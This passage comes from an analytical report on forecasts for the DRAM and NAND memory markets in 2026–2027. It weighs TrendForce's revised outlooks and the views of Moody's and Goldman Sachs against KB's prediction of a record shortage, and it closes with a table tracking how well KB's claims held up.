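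Both figures were below TrendForce's previous forecasts, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). But in May, TrendForce (2026) had forecast only $903.3 billion for DRAM in 2027, so it must have raised that forecast above $1.153 trillion over the summer or autumn before lowering it. The lowered DRAM forecast was still 28% higher than May's, so the cut reversed only part of the increase.

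The NAND revenue forecast implies a steep fall in prices during 2027. Revenue growth of 29% with 25–30% more bits would leave the average price per bit about the same as in 2026. But prices rose so much during 2026 that the fourth-quarter price was probably about 25% above the year's average. For the 2027 average to fall back to the 2026 average, contract prices would have to end 2027 roughly a third below their late-2026 level. This estimate is rough because a shift in sales between cheap chips and expensive SSDs would also change the average price.

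The November figures remove one objection to TrendForce's August estimate that memory would take 68% of cloud companies' capital expenditure. Combined with TrendForce's May revenue forecast, that estimate implied that all other buyers would spend 25% less on memory in 2027. With the November forecast, it implies that they would spend about 10% more. If the share were 57%, as KB estimated, they would spend about 22% more. The new total therefore doesn't show which share is right, and the 68% estimate still conflicts with TrendForce's forecast of AI server sales.

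By 27 November, the Chinese brokerage GF Securities had also lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM prices after some of the Chinese order cuts, although it expected DRAM to do better than NAND, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026).

### When DRAM prices might fall

TrendForce published two scenarios for DRAM on 27 November. In the main scenario, contract prices for conventional DRAM fall for the first time in the first quarter of 2028. In the weaker scenario, cloud companies slow their server purchases more sharply, buyers start using up their stocks, and prices fall in the last quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

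DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly since early in the fourth quarter. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports TrendForce's explanation that buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because of several risks, most of which had not yet materialised. American policy might delay data centres, and Nvidia might change how it finances "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. International tensions could also affect the flow of advanced chips and the leasing of computing power.

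TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reported the new outlook to readers who had seen KB's forecast in September. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasted it with the manufacturers' predictions. The new outlook did differ from that of SK hynix, which expected a shortage until 2030. But it did little to contradict KB's forecast for 2027, because TrendForce still expected DRAM to be scarce all that year.

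On 24 November, Goldman Sachs said 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, but it also sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix and urged caution about 2028, according to Yicai (第一财经). Its claim about 2027 is narrower than KB's, which covered all memory and the industry's whole history.

TrendForce's scenarios are harder to reconcile with KB's expectation of three years of record profits. If those years run from 2026 to 2028, prices would be falling at the start of the last one. In TrendForce's forecast, DRAM prices end 2027 only about 4% above that year's average, so even a modest decline would make the 2028 average lower. Manufacturers would then have to sell considerably more memory, or more of their most expensive products, to beat their 2027 profits.

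### Whether cloud companies would keep spending

On 3 December, the credit rating firms Moody's and Korea Investors Service (KIS) gave a joint briefing in Seoul. Sean Hwang of Moody's said that Samsung and SK hynix had been unable throughout 2026 to supply as much HBM and server DRAM as the big cloud companies wanted, and that these companies would have invested more if they could have got more memory. *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (Lee, 2026) reports that Moody's expected six of the cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Moody's saw little risk of cuts that year because the companies had already committed much of the money.

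Moody's, unlike a brokerage, does not depend on share trading, so its view is a useful addition to KB's. Morgan Stanley had also forecast in September that cloud capital expenditure would reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, with more than half going to memory. KB's estimates were close to these, at $1.3 trillion and 57%.

But the six companies' spending had exceeded the cash from their operations for the first time, and Hwang thought limits on their ability to raise capital might be emerging. Their operations had brought in nearly $650 billion over the previous 12 months. If that stayed the same and they spent $1 trillion in 2027, they would need about $350 billion more from savings, lenders or shareholders. Hwang expected investment in 2028 and 2029 to depend on whether AI developers could earn enough from their customers, and he did not know how long that would take.

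KIS expected Samsung and SK hynix to earn nearly 200 trillion won between them even if AI investment slowed. The newspaper presented the figure as reassuring, but the two companies earned about 191 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A full-year total of nearly 200 trillion won would be a fall of almost three-quarters from that rate. The reporter added the words "next year" to the quotation, and a fall that large would fit a later downturn better than 2027, for which Moody's expected little risk of spending cuts.

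### KB's forecast at the start of December

The evidence from late 2026 supports KB most clearly on DRAM and least on NAND.

| KB's claim | Evidence by early December | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Contract customers would claim most of the output in advance | About 80% of Samsung's 2027 output booked (KB), over 75% of Micron's | Held |
| Cloud companies would keep increasing their spending | North American plans rising, some Chinese orders falling | Mostly held |
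| DRAM would stay short in 2027 | TrendForce still expected a shortage all year | Held as a forecast |
| NAND would be short too | Spot prices falling, oversupply forecast for 2027 | Weakened badly |
| Profits would set records for three years | DRAM prices forecast to fall from early 2028 | Weakened |
| Demand would outgrow supply by over 10 points | No shipments for 2027 yet | Open |
| Supply would be the tightest in history | Goldman Sachs: perhaps the tightest in 15 years for DRAM | Open |

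Shipment figures for 2027 will show how fast supply grew, but inflated orders make demand harder to measure. Whether the 2027 shortage is historic also depends on the measure used. Conventional DRAM contract prices roughly quadrupled during 2026, and a rise of 8–31% in 2027 would be far smaller. Judged by how fast prices rose, 2026 was probably the tightest year. KB could still be right about 2027 if manufacturers fill a smaller share of real demand than in any earlier year, or if customers without contracts find almost nothing to buy.
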